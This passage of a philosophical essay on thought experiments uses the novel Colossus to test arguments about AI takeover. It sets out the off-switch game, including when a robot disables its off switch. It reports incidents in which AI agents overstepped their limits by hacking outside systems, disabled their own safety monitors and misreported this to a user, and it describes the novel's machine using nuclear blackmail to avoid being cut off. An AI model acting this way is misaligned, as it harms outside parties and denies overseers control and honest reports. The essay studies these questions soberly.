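They differ on whether the machine's aims match what people want. Banks stipulates that they mostly do, and Jones that they do not. Colossus and the Minds all have plenty of intelligence and power, and in practice nobody can switch off a Mind any more than they can Colossus. Colossus even claims to be improving humanity, and expects Forbin to love it in the end. Physicists could settle the dispute about the spinning disk because they already knew how rigid bodies behave. Settling this one would take facts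 about how real machines come to have their aims, which neither novelist could supply.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the difference more exact with a small mathematical model. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human, where U may be negative. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait, leaving the human free to press the off switch. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what U is.

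Suppose that the human knows what U is and decides rationally. The human will allow the action if U is positive and press the switch if U is negative, so deferring is worth whichever is larger, U or 0. That can never be less than U, and it can never be less than 0. The same is therefore true of the averages. Writing E for the average over all the values that the robot thinks U might have, weighted by their probabilities:

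E[max(U,0)] ≥ max(E[U],0)

The left side is the robot's expected payoff from deferring, and the right side is its expected payoff from the better of its other two options. For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

| Option | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
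| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | +6 |

The robot does best by deferring, because it learns something from the human's choice. It needs no special instruction to leave the switch alone.

A robot that is certain of its goal learns nothing from the human. If it is sure the action is worth +10, it expects 10 whether it acts at once or defers to a perfectly rational human. If it also thinks the human will wrongly press the switch one time in ten, deferring is worth only 9, so the robot does better to disable the switch. Refusing to defer isn't always bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

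How much human error a robot should tolerate depends on how unsure it is. The robot in the table should defer to anyone who makes the wrong choice less than about 43 per cent of the time. A more confident robot might give the good outcome a probability of 0.95 and the bad one 0.05. For this robot, acting at once is worth 8.5 and deferring to a perfect human is worth 9.5, so it should override anyone who chooses wrongly more than about one time in ten. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot has and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

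All of this assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human. If it has some unrelated goal, the human's decision carries no information about how to achieve that goal. The switch is then only a hazard to the robot, which has no reason to leave it working.

Colossus might have a goal of its own, or it might be certain about what is good for people and wrong. Its last conversation with Forbin fits the second reading better. A Mind is also confident about what is good for people, but Banks makes it right. Although the novels end differently, in both a superior machine trusts its own judgement and does not leave the final decision to people, and the outcome depends on whether that judgement is correct. Neither novel has a machine that keeps its off switch because it is unsure of its aims. If engineers can build one, C9 is false, because a machine could then be very capable and still give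 way when its makers object. The model cannot settle whether they can, but its assumptions are explicit, which makes it easier to check than either novel.

### Recent incidents as support for the premises

When Jones wrote *Colossus*, the best support for C4 was general reasoning about goals and obstacles. There is now some evidence from real systems.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computers during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the real internet. In the worst case, a model uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic concluded that its models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way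 favoured continuing, and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. Its researchers re-ran the worst case from various points with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model continued much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

OpenAI described two incidents in October 2026 involving agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent took an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the company's security team. Another removed a monitor from a program to match the design it was copying, then told the user that it had not. OpenAI suggests that this may be a "benign" kind of over-persistence but admits that it has no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own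 safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring off. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not count the two incidents among its most severe.

Earlier in the year, OpenAI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during internal tests. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to spend on a task that might be impossible. This finding bears on when C4 is likely to hold.

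These incidents support a modest version of C4. Capable systems sometimes continue a task when their makers would want them to stop, and sometimes disable a safeguard in the process. A system can do this without any ambition of its own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercises it had set and no attempts to evade oversight. Colossus also starts by doing its job, and Forbin agrees to link it with Guardian because the link seems to serve the country's defence.

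But nothing in these cases supports C7. The companies never lost the ability to stop their models, so these were not cases of rogue AI. OpenAI describes a monitor that can pause a model's session and alert the user when the model seems to be bypassing a limit. None of these systems threatened anyone to keep running, and no government had sealed one up with its missiles.

Any support C4 has gained comes from the incidents, not the novel. Someone who read all of *Colossus* in 1966 had none of this evidence, and an engineer can get all of it from the companies' reports without ever having heard of Jones. On the argument view, the novel could at most suggest to the engineer which premises to investigate.

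### One thought experiment and several arguments

Michael Bishop, a philosopher at Florida State University, thinks the history of physics includes a case the argument view cannot handle. Einstein imagined a box full of light, with a clock that opens a shutter at a set moment to let one particle of light escape. Weighing the box before and after would give the particle's energy, and the clock would give the time of its release. Hnizdo notes in *On Bohr's response to the clock-in-the-box thought experiment of Einstein* that Einstein wanted to disprove the uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely the energy and the time can both have definite values. Niels Bohr replied that weighing the box moves it slightly in the earth's gravity. By Einstein's own theory, this movement changes the rate of the clock, and the resulting uncertainty about the time is enough to save the principle.

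Bishop, in *Why Thought Experiments are Not Arguments* (1999), argues that Einstein and Bohr disagreed about the outcome of the same thought experiment and used different arguments to reconstruct it. If one thought experiment was reconstructed as two different arguments, it cannot have been either of them. Norton replies that there were two thought experiments, since Einstein's box was in a classical space and time and Bohr's was in a relativistic one. If that difference is ignored so that the two count as one thought experiment, the two arguments can be counted as one as well.

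Bishop and Norton seem to disagree mostly about how to count thought experiments. One reader of *Colossus* may conclude that every defence computer needs an off switch, and another that no state should build a defence computer at all. It would be odd to say that they had read different novels because they took different arguments from *Colossus*, so Bishop has the better case against identifying a novel with an argument. But Norton's thesis about justification still holds, because each reader has only as much reason for their conclusion as their own argument gives them.

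### Where the premises come from

If a thought experiment is only as good as its premises, then on the argument view its worth depends largely on what justifies those premises. Norton says that they come from experience, and that people may hold them explicitly or tacitly. Nobody has to be told that space does not run out, for example, because whenever people have been unable to pass an edge, something on the other side has stopped them.

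Stuart thinks that imagination sometimes supplies a premise, and that Norton's reconstructions hide this. In 1905 Einstein compared a wire moving near a magnet at rest with a magnet moving near a wire at rest. The same current flows in both cases, but the accepted theory explained it in two completely different ways. In Norton's reconstruction, the first premise is that the theory distinguishes between situations that no observation can tell apart. The later steps are about how to build theories and about failed attempts to detect absolute rest, and Stuart points out that these have little to do with imagining magnets and wires. Einstein's readers use their imagination to find support for the first premise, and the argument starts only after that.

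Norton has answered a similar claim from Gendler, who thinks that imagining a particular case adds something that argument cannot. Norton asks what ensures that imagination preserves truth if it turns a person's stored experience into a conclusion by some means other than argument. This is a good question, but it doesn't show that imagination is never reliable. It may be reliable when the person has enough of the right experience, as with the hiker who can tell whether a jump across a stream would succeed.

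Readers of *Colossus* probably have the wrong kind of experience for C4. They know how ambitious people behave when someone tries to take away their power, so the machine's blackmail may seem inevitable to them. But the President's government trusted the machine because it lacked the fear and envy that make people behave that way. Norton's method is useful here even if Stuart is right about imagination, because a reader who writes out the argument has to state "computers behave like threatened dictators" as a premise, and can then see how little supports it.

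### The clash with Norton's theory of induction

Norton also has a theory of induction, which he calls the material theory. A chemist who finds that one pure sample of bismuth melts at 271 °C can infer that all pure samples do, because pure samples of an element generally have the same melting point. Someone who finds that one piece of wax melts at 91 °C cannot infer that all wax does, because wax is a name for many different mixtures. Both inferences go from some cases to all cases, so their form can't be what makes the first one good. Norton thinks that every good induction depends on local facts, like the one about the melting points of elements.

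Stuart argues that this clashes with the argument view. In defending the reliability thesis, Norton holds that a good thought experiment has a structure that readers can recognise from the text alone. But many thought experiments are inductive. According to the material theory, readers must judge an induction by the relevant facts, not its structure, and those facts may not be in the text. Stuart had already argued in *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) that by empiricist standards logical form never really justifies a thought experiment, and that empiricists should judge thought experiments more as they judge laboratory experiments.

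The clash also affects Norton's evidence for his own view. He has rebuilt many thought experiments as arguments, found each time that the argument justified exactly as much as the original, and inferred that this is true of all thought experiments. This inference is inductive, so by his own material theory it needs a fact about thought experiments to justify it. The obvious candidate is that thought experiments and arguments both get their justification from their form, but under the material theory this is false of the inductive ones.

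In correspondence, Norton suggested in reply to Stuart that inductive thought experiments and inductive arguments might justify their conclusions equally well, since both consist of something that gives support and something that receives it. Stuart answers that laboratory experiments also fit this description, as does seeing raindrops through a window and concluding that it is raining, yet neither is an argument. He also argues that a thought experiment and its reconstruction might depend on different facts. He proposes that Norton keep the original view for deductive thought experiments. For inductive ones, Norton would reconstruct as an argument only the step from the imagined case to the general claim, and would give up both the elimination thesis and the claim about psychology.

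Norton would lose a good deal by accepting this, but the analysis of *Colossus* would hardly change. Stuart would still rebuild step C9, which generalizes from one computer to all computers capable of the job. On the material theory, C9 needs some fact that makes capable computers alike in their aims and persistence, as samples of bismuth are alike in their melting point.

So far AI systems look more like wax. Anthropic built a test that recreated parts of its incidents, with a task that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. The model from the worst incident took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models from the same company did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic also found that more training exercises aimed at good conduct reduced the biased reasoning. If the tendency varies this much within one company and changes with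 training, it depends on how people build the machine. It may be reasonable to infer from one model to another that the same engineers trained in nearly the same way, but not to a defence computer that somebody else built by other methods.

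## Gendler's view that imagining a particular case adds something

Tamar Gendler, a philosopher at Yale University, does not rely on Brown's idea that we can perceive laws, but she also denies that a thought experiment is worth only as much as its argument. People remember a great deal that they have never put into words, and she thinks imagining a particular case lets them use it. If so, a reader who pictures the events of *Colossus* might learn something they would not learn from a list of the novel's premises. How much they learn depends on which events they picture, because readers have plenty of experience with officials and rivals but none with sealed defence computers.

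### Whether reading a novel is performing a thought experiment

Under Gendler's definition, a thought experiment requires imagining a specific case in order to test a hypothesis. A reader of *Colossus* easily imagines a specific case. But most people read novels for pleasure, and someone who reads this one to pass the time is not testing a hypothesis. That reader has not performed a thought experiment in Gendler's sense, even if the book changes their mind.

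Whoever does the reasoning supplies the purpose, so the same book can serve both kinds of reader. A reader who asks whether their own country could lose control of its missiles in this way has begun a thought experiment, whether or not Jones had that question in mind.

Galileo's case still differs from a novel, because Salviati states Aristotle's rule before he asks anyone to imagine the stones, so Simplicio knows in advance what would count against it. A reader of a novel usually settles on a hypothesis after learning how the story ends, and a laboratory researcher who did that would not have tested the hypothesis. The reader could stop halfway and predict what the governments will do, but the rest of the plot only reveals what Jones decided and can't confirm the prediction. Any test would have to come from what the reader can work out about the situation.

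### Four elephants in a living room

In *Thought Experiments Rethought—and Reperceived* (2004), Gendler's main example is the question of whether four elephants would fit comfortably in a neighbour's living room if the furniture were removed. Most people can answer, and they do so by picturing the elephants in the room and inspecting the picture. The belief they form is new, since they had never considered the question, and it is justified, because they have been in the room and know roughly how big an elephant is.

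Someone could instead measure the floor, look up the dimensions of an elephant and do the arithmetic. But most people who answer the question know neither set of figures, so it is hard to believe that they are calculating. Gendler calls beliefs formed by picturing the scene quasi-observational, meaning that they rely largely on a mental image where they would normally rely on seeing the thing. She accepts that the method is fallible and claims only that in some contexts it is reliable enough to justify a belief.

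The idea goes back to Ernst Mach, who thought that people take in far more through their senses than they turn into explicit beliefs. Picha (2011), in *How to Reconstruct a Thought Experiment*, compares Mach's picture of the mind to a storeroom with dark corners, from which a thought experiment can bring things into the light. The result counts as new knowledge if knowing something requires being able to say why you believe it. If people can know things without being aware of their reasons, they already knew the answer before the thought experiment.

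The elephant example also shows where the method stops working. If the question is whether the floor would hold, people can picture it holding or collapsing with equal ease, because they have seen the room from many angles but have never seen how much weight it takes to break the boards. By contrast, nobody can picture forty elephants standing comfortably in an ordinary living room. As a rough test, if someone can imagine every outcome equally well, their imagination isn't drawing on anything they know, and the outcome they happen to imagine is no evidence.

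### Experiments on mental images

Gendler cites psychological research to show that images and feelings contribute to reasoning. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of block figures, often drawn from different angles, and asked whether both drawings showed the same figure. The time people needed rose steadily with the difference in angle, from about one second for no difference to more than four seconds for a half turn. They seemed to be turning the figure in their heads at about 60 degrees a second. If they had been comparing lists of features, the angle should have made little difference.

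The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied people with damage to part of the frontal lobes. Many of them could describe the likely consequences of a choice, yet they made disastrous choices in their own lives. Damasio's group had them play a card game with four decks. Two decks paid large prizes but had occasional penalties heavy enough to lose the player money in the long run, while the other two paid less but left the player ahead. Healthy players gradually moved to the better decks, and they began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad one. The patients didn't sweat beforehand, and they kept returning to the bad decks. To explain this, Damasio proposed that people mark remembered outcomes with bodily feelings, which guide them when they imagine doing something similar.

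This supports Gendler's claim that imagining an action can call up knowledge that people don't use when given only a description. But the healthy players' unease was reliable because they had already lost money on those decks. A reader may feel just as uneasy when the President switches Colossus on, without ever having dealt with such a machine.

Of the three experiments, the one the psychologist Daniel Reisberg describes is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a mental image is a picture in the head. People memorised an unfamiliar shape, the outline of Texas turned on its side. None of them recognised Texas in their mental image, even when they imagined turning it upright. When the experimenters told them to think of a different side of the shape as its top, about half did. With a drawing on paper, they could have just turned the page. A mental image seems to come with an understanding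 of what it is an image of, and people have trouble finding anything in it that doesn't fit that understanding. So, as Gendler argues, the way people take in a case affects what they can discover from it. But a reader who already thinks of Colossus as a kind of person may discover only what a person would do.

### Gendler's argument from Galileo's stones

Gendler first made her case against Norton with Galileo's falling stones, in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998). She claims that reasoning about particular things in an imagined scenario can justify a conclusion that a plain argument from the same initial information could not. On her view, if Simplicio starts with only what he already believes, the stones give him a better reason to change his mind than an argument without them would. This claim is compatible with textbook arguments for Galileo's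 conclusion, since those can use information Simplicio lacks, and it goes beyond the uncontroversial point that the stones make the reasoning easier to teach.

She reduces the plain argument to three lines:

1. The natural speed of two joined bodies lies between the speeds of the two.
2. The weight of two joined bodies is the sum of their weights.
3. Therefore natural speed is not proportional to weight.

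A determined Aristotelian has four ways of avoiding the conclusion, which Picha sets out:

- Nothing in nature fixes how fast joined bodies fall, and Aristotle's rule covers only single bodies.
- Nothing in nature fixes how much joined bodies weigh.
- The answer depends on whether the two have really become one body. If they have, their weights and speeds both add up. If they are still two, the pair's weight and speed both lie in between.
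- The answer depends on how firmly they are joined, so a loose knot and a weld would give different weights and speeds.

These replies sound desperate, but the three lines don't rule them out. To do that, Galileo would have to add that nature fixes the weight and speed of joined bodies just as it does for single ones, and that counting something as one body or two is up to us and makes no physical difference. These are metaphysical claims, and the Aristotelian may well reject them.

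If we imagine the actual stones tied together with a thread, and then joined with a dab of glue instead, it is very hard to believe that the glue makes the pair suddenly weigh more, or fall at a different speed because there is now one object instead of two. We can see this without a theory of what makes something one object. Gendler thinks this is how imagining the case leads the Aristotelian to accept the premises, and that "no austere argumentative reconstruction" could do the same.

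Picha, who defends Norton, replies that Gendler made the plain argument look weak by stating it so abstractly. Gendler also left out Aristotle's own rule, although much of the original's force comes from using the opponent's belief against him. Picha puts the rule back and restates the other premises in ordinary words: when two bodies are joined, the slower one slows the faster one, and two bodies together weigh more than the heavier one alone. Neither premise is about a particular stone, and both are as believable as anything in Galileo's story.

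People also don't need metaphysics to accept the premises. Children learn the premise about speed by running hand in hand with someone slower, and the premise about weight by carrying things. Someone could use Gendler's extra principles to defend the premises against a challenge, but that does not make those principles the reason people accept the premises. Picha compares this to Pythagoras's theorem, which most people believe because a teacher told them, long before they see a proof. On this view, the stones only illustrate principles that Simplicio already had good reason to accept.

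This is a strong reply to the claim that only an imagined case can close off the four escape routes. It is less convincing about the role of the stones. Picha says they help people see that the familiar principles also hold in free fall. But Simplicio doubts this when he suggests that the small stone might press down on the large one and speed it up. Someone can be sure that a slow runner holds back a fast one and still wonder whether falling stones behave the same way. If imagining the stones helps settle that, it contributes to the justification and is not just a teaching aid. Picha defends Norton only on the case of Galileo's stones, and does not claim that every thought experiment can do without its details.

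Norton's question of what could make imagination reliable, if it does not work by argument, still needs an answer. In the elephant example, familiarity with the room seems to make it reliable, unless inspecting a mental picture counts as an argument, as it would on Norton's very broad definition.

### Mental models and the judgement of what is relevant

Gendler needs some account of how picturing a thing can produce a true belief about it. On the most popular account, people build a mental model of the situation and run it forward. Nancy Nersessian proposed this for science in *In the Theoretician's Laboratory* (1993), and Nenad Miščević arrived at much the same idea independently. Brown, in *Miščević*, calls the account extremely plausible, although it competes with his own.

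On Miščević's account, readers use the text of a thought experiment as instructions for building a mental model, and they learn from the model rather than from the sentences. Miščević took the idea of mental models from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird. According to Davies, Miščević thinks that people running a model draw partly on innate abilities and partly on what they retain from their experience of the world.

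The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this one of the most promising accounts, but notes that it has to explain how a model, which is not made of statements, can change beliefs, which are. The encyclopedia suggests that intuitions might connect the two. That would explain why people so often report simply seeing what would happen, but not when they should trust what they see.

There is some evidence that experts reason this way. Clement (2009), in *The role of imagistic simulation in scientific thought experiments*, analysed what scientifically trained people said as they thought aloud, and found that some of their thought experiments seemed powerful enough to discredit an existing theory. For physical reasoning in general, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports no strong consensus on whether people run simulations or apply rules of thumb to what they perceive. Either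 method would serve Gendler's purposes if it were reliable, but neither always is. For example, many people expect a ball that shoots out of a curved tube to keep curving, though they have watched balls roll all their lives.

Past experience is therefore not enough, because people also have to pick the right part of it. The philosopher Kristian Camilleri has revised Gendler's view to account for this. Camilleri grants Norton that someone working through a thought experiment develops an argument, but holds that they must first ask themselves what they already know and judge which of it applies to the imagined case. This takes skill, and someone can reason flawlessly from badly chosen premises.

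For example, the astronomer Tycho Brahe and Galileo imagined nearly the same scene, in which someone throws an object straight up inside a moving ship, but they expected different results. Tycho was sure that the object would come down in a different place than if the ship were still, and that the gap would grow with the ship's speed. Galileo was sure that in a closed cabin on a steadily moving ship, the motion would make no difference. Unlike Tycho, he saw that the object already shares the ship's motion when it leaves the hand. Tycho presumably found the wrong result just as easy to picture as Galileo found the right one.

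A reader of *Colossus* has to make the same kind of judgement. They can think of the computer as a dictator, as a guard dog that no longer obeys its owner, or as a thermostat that somebody set wrongly and locked. Each comparison suggests something different about what the machine will do next, and nothing in the reader's experience settles which is right.

### Which events in *Colossus* a reader can imagine reliably

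If imagination is only as good as the experience behind it, some parts of the novel deserve more trust than others.

| Event in *Colossus* | What a reader can draw on |
|---|---|
| The President gladly hands over a dreadful responsibility | Bosses and officials who delegate decisions they would hate to make |
| The project goes ahead despite its designer's misgivings | Managers who overrule a worried specialist |
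| Two rival states each arm a machine against the other | Rivals who expect the worst and prepare for it |
| The governments cut the link only once they are frightened | People who ignore a risk until it alarms them |
| The governments give in while missiles are in the air | Threats and ransoms, though on a far smaller scale |
| Colossus wants a link to Guardian | Nothing close |
| Colossus fires a missile to get the link back | Human blackmailers |
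| Colossus tells Forbin that he will come to love it | Human tyrants |

For the first five events, the reader is in a position much like that of the neighbour with the elephants. They may never have thought about how a government would treat a machine that promised to handle nuclear war for it. But when they imagine it, they can draw on what they have learned from years of watching people in offices, families and parliaments, much of which they could not state as premises. If it then seems to them that officials would behave as the novel describes, that is some reason to believe they would.

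This reason is modest because few readers have seen a government make a decision about nuclear weapons, and their picture of how it happens may come largely from other novels and films. Readers also disagree, and the SFFWorld reviewer, for example, found the characters too trusting. Two people who disagreed about the elephants could check by looking at the living room, but these readers would have to look at how governments have actually bought and tested weapons.

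The last three events are different because the only blackmailers and tyrants readers know of are human. To predict what Colossus will do, readers imagine what they would want if somebody tried to cut them off from the only other being like them. This works well with other people, who are built like them and want many of the same things. But when readers do this with Colossus, they assume that the machine is like them, which is the point in question, so their expectation that it will fight back reflects how people would react.

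The novel makes this mistake easy, since Colossus bargains, threatens and finally talks to Forbin about love. Readers today have seen computers hold conversations, which very few people had in 1966. But a system that learned to write from human writing will sound human whatever else is true of it, so talking to one is a poor guide to what it would do with missiles.

The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes would rule out such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that no thought experiment is well conceived if it treats a computer as a person. She argued that the laws describing human beings are connected, so someone who changes one in imagination cannot know what else would have to change. By the encyclopedia's account, this is much too strict. Physicists learn a good deal by asking whether stars would have formed if gravity had weakened with the cube of distance instead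 of the square, although that breaks a law of nature.

The example is a good one, but physicists can calculate what a different law of gravity would do by changing one term in an equation and keeping the rest. No equation describes what a defence computer wants, so a reader who takes away its fear and envy cannot work out what remains. Wilkes was wrong to ban such cases, but her worry applies better to *Colossus* than to the example about stars.

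### How exceptional cases mislead

Gendler raises a related worry in her own work on the limits of thought experiments. Many everyday concepts rest on features that usually go together but don't have to. People can judge ordinary cases well by relying on all these features at once. When a philosopher imagines a case that separates the features, people still judge by habit, and the habit may no longer fit. Her doctoral dissertation, *Imaginary Exceptions* (1996), argues that judgements about such cases are "often distorted or even inverted".

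Her main examples concern personal identity, meaning what makes someone the same person over time. *Gendler on Why We Can't Trust Thought Experiments on Personal Identity* explains her argument in "Exceptional Persons" that people recognise each other in daily life by signs such as a face or a voice, not by checking the conditions that strictly make someone the same person. This works because the signs and the conditions nearly always coincide. In an imaginary case they may not, so judgments based on the signs may be wrong.

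One such case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a new body, and two people wake up, both remembering his life. He cannot be identical with both, since they are two people, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. Yet it would be strange for him to dread the operation as he would dread death. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters when people care about their own future. In *Personal identity and thought-experiments*, Gendler accepts that the man would have reason to care about both survivors, but denies that Parfit's conclusion follows. What explains or justifies a relation may not be strictly required for it. Concern for one's future might make sense in ordinary life *because* the future person will be oneself, and still make sense in an exceptional case where that is not so.

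Her critics have a point too. *Gendler on Why We Can't Trust Thought Experiments on Personal Identity* argues that she mishandles her central example. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* tested the common suspicion that people judge these cases inconsistently, and did not find it. This weakens the charge that the judgements are noise, but doesn't show that they are right, because people who share a habit will make the same mistake consistently. *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (2017) uses the mental-model account to defend such thought experiments against Wilkes. However, Meier (2022), in *Can thought experiments solve problems of personal identity?*, argues that imagined situations very far from the actual world have been conspicuously ineffective in this debate.

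*Colossus* separates traits that readers have always found together. Every being they have known to plan, bargain and keep secrets has also had a body to protect, a fear of death and a dislike of taking orders. Jones describes a machine that plans and bargains without fear, hate or envy. The President judges it by habit. The dangerous people he has known were angry, frightened or jealous, so he assumes that a machine with none of those feelings is safe. Many readers rely on the same association of traits to reach the opposite verdict. The clever beings they have known wanted to be free, so they assume a clever machine will too. Neither the President nor these readers had a good reason for their verdict, although the novel's ending makes the readers look right and the President wrong.

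Gendler also argues in *Imaginary Exceptions* that exceptional cases are indispensable, because without them people would mistake accidental regularities for deeper truths. If danger and anger have always gone together, the only way to ask whether one depends on the other is to find or imagine a case of one without the other. *Colossus* is useful for raising that question, but answering it takes knowledge of how machines come to act as they do.

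### What the novel can support on Gendler's view

Gendler's view gives the novel a little more weight than Norton's does as evidence for a possibility claim. On Norton's argument view, the plot shows at most that the events are consistent with one another. But a reader who pictures a government sealing its own missile computer, and recognises how officials behave, has some reason to think that real governments could do this. The reader has no such recognition to support the other half of the claim, that engineers could build a computer that would then turn on them, and knows only that the idea is coherent.

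Imagining the case likewise supports only part of a conditional claim. Readers can judge fairly well that if a computer already had the missiles and was willing to use them to get its way, frightened governments would give in, and would start resisting too late. They can check this by changing the details, as one can swap the thread for glue. If the President were tall and patient, or the story were set in another country, it would still be hard to imagine a government letting its cities burn over a data link. The claim that a capable computer *would* become willing to use the missiles fails this check. Readers can imagine Colossus obeying, sulking, breaking down or asking for instructions as easily as what Jones wrote, just as they can imagine the living-room floor holding or giving way.

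Gendler's view helps little with claims about likelihood, because picturing one case does not show how often such cases occur. A reader with long experience of government might have a rough sense of how often officials ignore warnings, and the novel could prompt them to use it. But the likelihood of the whole chain of events also depends on how often machines like Colossus would turn on their makers, and nobody has experience of that.

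The novel is most useful for understanding, and Gendler's later work suggests why. Gendler (2007), in *Philosophical thought experiments, intuitions, and cognitive equilibrium*, argues that a concrete case can engage ways of thinking that an abstract description of the same content does not. An old example is the biblical story of King David, who has taken another man's wife and arranged the man's death. The prophet Nathan tells him about a rich man who stole a poor man's only lamb, and David is furious with the rich man until Nathan tells him that he, David, is that man. David had known all the facts but had not applied his own sense of justice to them. Similarly, an official who has read many times that secure systems are hard to correct might first grasp what this means on reading that Forbin has to disarm warheads in secret because he built no other way to intervene.

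But concrete details can also evoke the wrong ideas. In *Intuition, Imagination, and Philosophical Methodology*, Doggett recounts an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin in which people watched someone pour sugar into two bottles, then label one "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to eat from the second bottle, though they knew it held sugar. Gendler explains this with a state she calls alief, an automatic mix of image, feeling and impulse that can persist against what a person believes. Doggett is not sure that the distinction between concrete and abstract presentation is clear enough to support everything she builds on it, and leaves open whether familiar kinds of mental state could explain such cases. Whatever the explanation, people reacted to the word "poison" despite the "not" in front of it. Jones's readers may similarly react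 to Colossus as if it felt hate, because it behaves that way for the rest of the book, even though they learn early on that it feels none.

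## Elgin's view that fiction shows patterns by exemplifying them

Catherine Elgin, a philosopher at Harvard University, thinks readers can learn from a novel even if it doesn't prove anything. Brown, Norton and Gendler try to explain how an imagined case could justify a belief, while Elgin is more interested in how it could improve someone's understanding. She thinks novels, thought experiments and laboratory experiments do this in the same way, by making some feature easy to notice. On her view, a reader of *Colossus* learns what to look for in real systems but still has to check whether it is there.

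### What a fabric swatch shows

Elgin (1993), in *Understanding*, says that a thing exemplifies a feature if it both has the feature and refers to it, an idea she takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. For example, a swatch of herringbone tweed exemplifies its pattern, colour, texture and weave. It also has a size and an age, but customers ignore these because they and their tailors use the swatch to refer only to features of the cloth.

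To exemplify a feature, an object must have it and also serve as a sample of it. House paint spilled on a rug is obviously sticky and runny, but nobody treats the spill as a sample of anything. Jackson Pollock's painting *Number One*, with its drips and spatters, draws attention to the same properties, which all paint has and most viewers have stopped noticing. It also helps if the sample is convenient. Elgin (2012), in *Ejemplos elocuentes*, points out that the roof of a crocodile's mouth is a distinctive yellowish pink, but a paint company would do better to print the colour on a card than to send its customers to see the crocodile.

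The maker of a sample doesn't decide what it exemplifies. The physicists Albert Michelson and Edward Morley set out to measure the earth's drift through the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light. They compared how long light took to travel equal distances in different directions, and found no drift. Physicists now treat the experiment as a display of the constant speed of light, a feature every torch beam has but none makes visible. Nobody could interpret the experiment that way until Einstein's theory introduced the concepts nearly twenty years later. *Colossus* may likewise exemplify something Jones never had in mind.

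### From the laboratory to the novel

Borstner and Todorović describe two stages in Elgin's argument that fiction works this way. She starts with laboratory experiments. An experimenter removes some influences and holds others fixed so that one feature stands out. Fehige and Stuart (2014), in *Introduction*, report her example of the Miller–Urey experiment, in which chemists made organic compounds from inorganic ones under conditions meant to resemble those on the early earth. The experiment exemplified a route from one kind of compound to the other, so chemists could learn from it about any other place where matter had taken that route. The experiment did not show whether the early earth was such a place, and many geochemists now think its atmosphere differed from the gases in the flask.

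In a thought experiment, the thinker also fixes the laws and starting conditions, leaves out whatever they consider irrelevant, and works out what follows. Since nobody carries it out, a thought experiment can't exemplify anything physical. According to Fehige and Stuart, Elgin holds that it exemplifies abstract patterns and relations instead.

The second stage extends this to fiction. A novelist also selects and arranges circumstances so that a pattern stands out, and Elgin sees no reason why a long thought experiment could not do this if a short one can. (Borstner and Todorović reply that a novel's extra detail stops the pattern from being isolated.) Fiction also has an advantage over life, where people can rarely be sure of anyone's motives. In *War and Peace*, Tolstoy can make it clear that Pierre sincerely means to reform, although he never does. A reader who took a lack of improvement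 as proof of insincerity has to reconsider, though probably only because they recognise people they know in Pierre.

Sophocles' *Oedipus Rex* is on Fehige and Stuart's list of the fictions Elgin discusses. The play is a good test of the old saying, which its chorus repeats at the end, that we should call nobody happy until they are dead. The saying is hard to test against ordinary lives, because people's luck tends to turn for several reasons at once and it is hard to say how happy they were before. Oedipus's case is clearer. When the play opens, he is king of Thebes, with a wife, children and the gratitude of a city he once saved. He has already killed his father and married his mother without knowing it, and finding out is enough to ruin him.

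The play therefore exemplifies how happiness can depend on facts that the happy person doesn't know. It shows anyone who thought that power, family and honour made a person safely happy how they might not. But it doesn't show how many happy people are in this position, and it only partly supports the saying, because our judgement of Oedipus depends so much on where the story stops. In Sophocles' later play *Oedipus at Colonus*, he dies with the favour of the gods, so someone who waited until then to judge him might call him fortunate.

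### How a falsehood can help

It may seem odd that people could understand the world better by way of something false. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues that scientists do this all the time. For example, they often predict how a gas will behave by treating its molecules as spheres that do not attract one another, which gives a simple formula:

pV = nRT

Here p is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. Real molecules are not perfect spheres, and they do attract one another. A more accurate formula adds a series of corrections:

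pV/nRT = 1 + B/v + C/v² + D/v³ + …

In this version v is the volume per unit of gas, and B, C and D depend on the forces between molecules. When the gas is thin, v is large and the corrections are tiny. The simple formula's falsehood is harmless for carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure, where the gas departs from it by about half a per cent. It is serious at fifty times that pressure, where the gas takes up roughly a third less space than the formula predicts.

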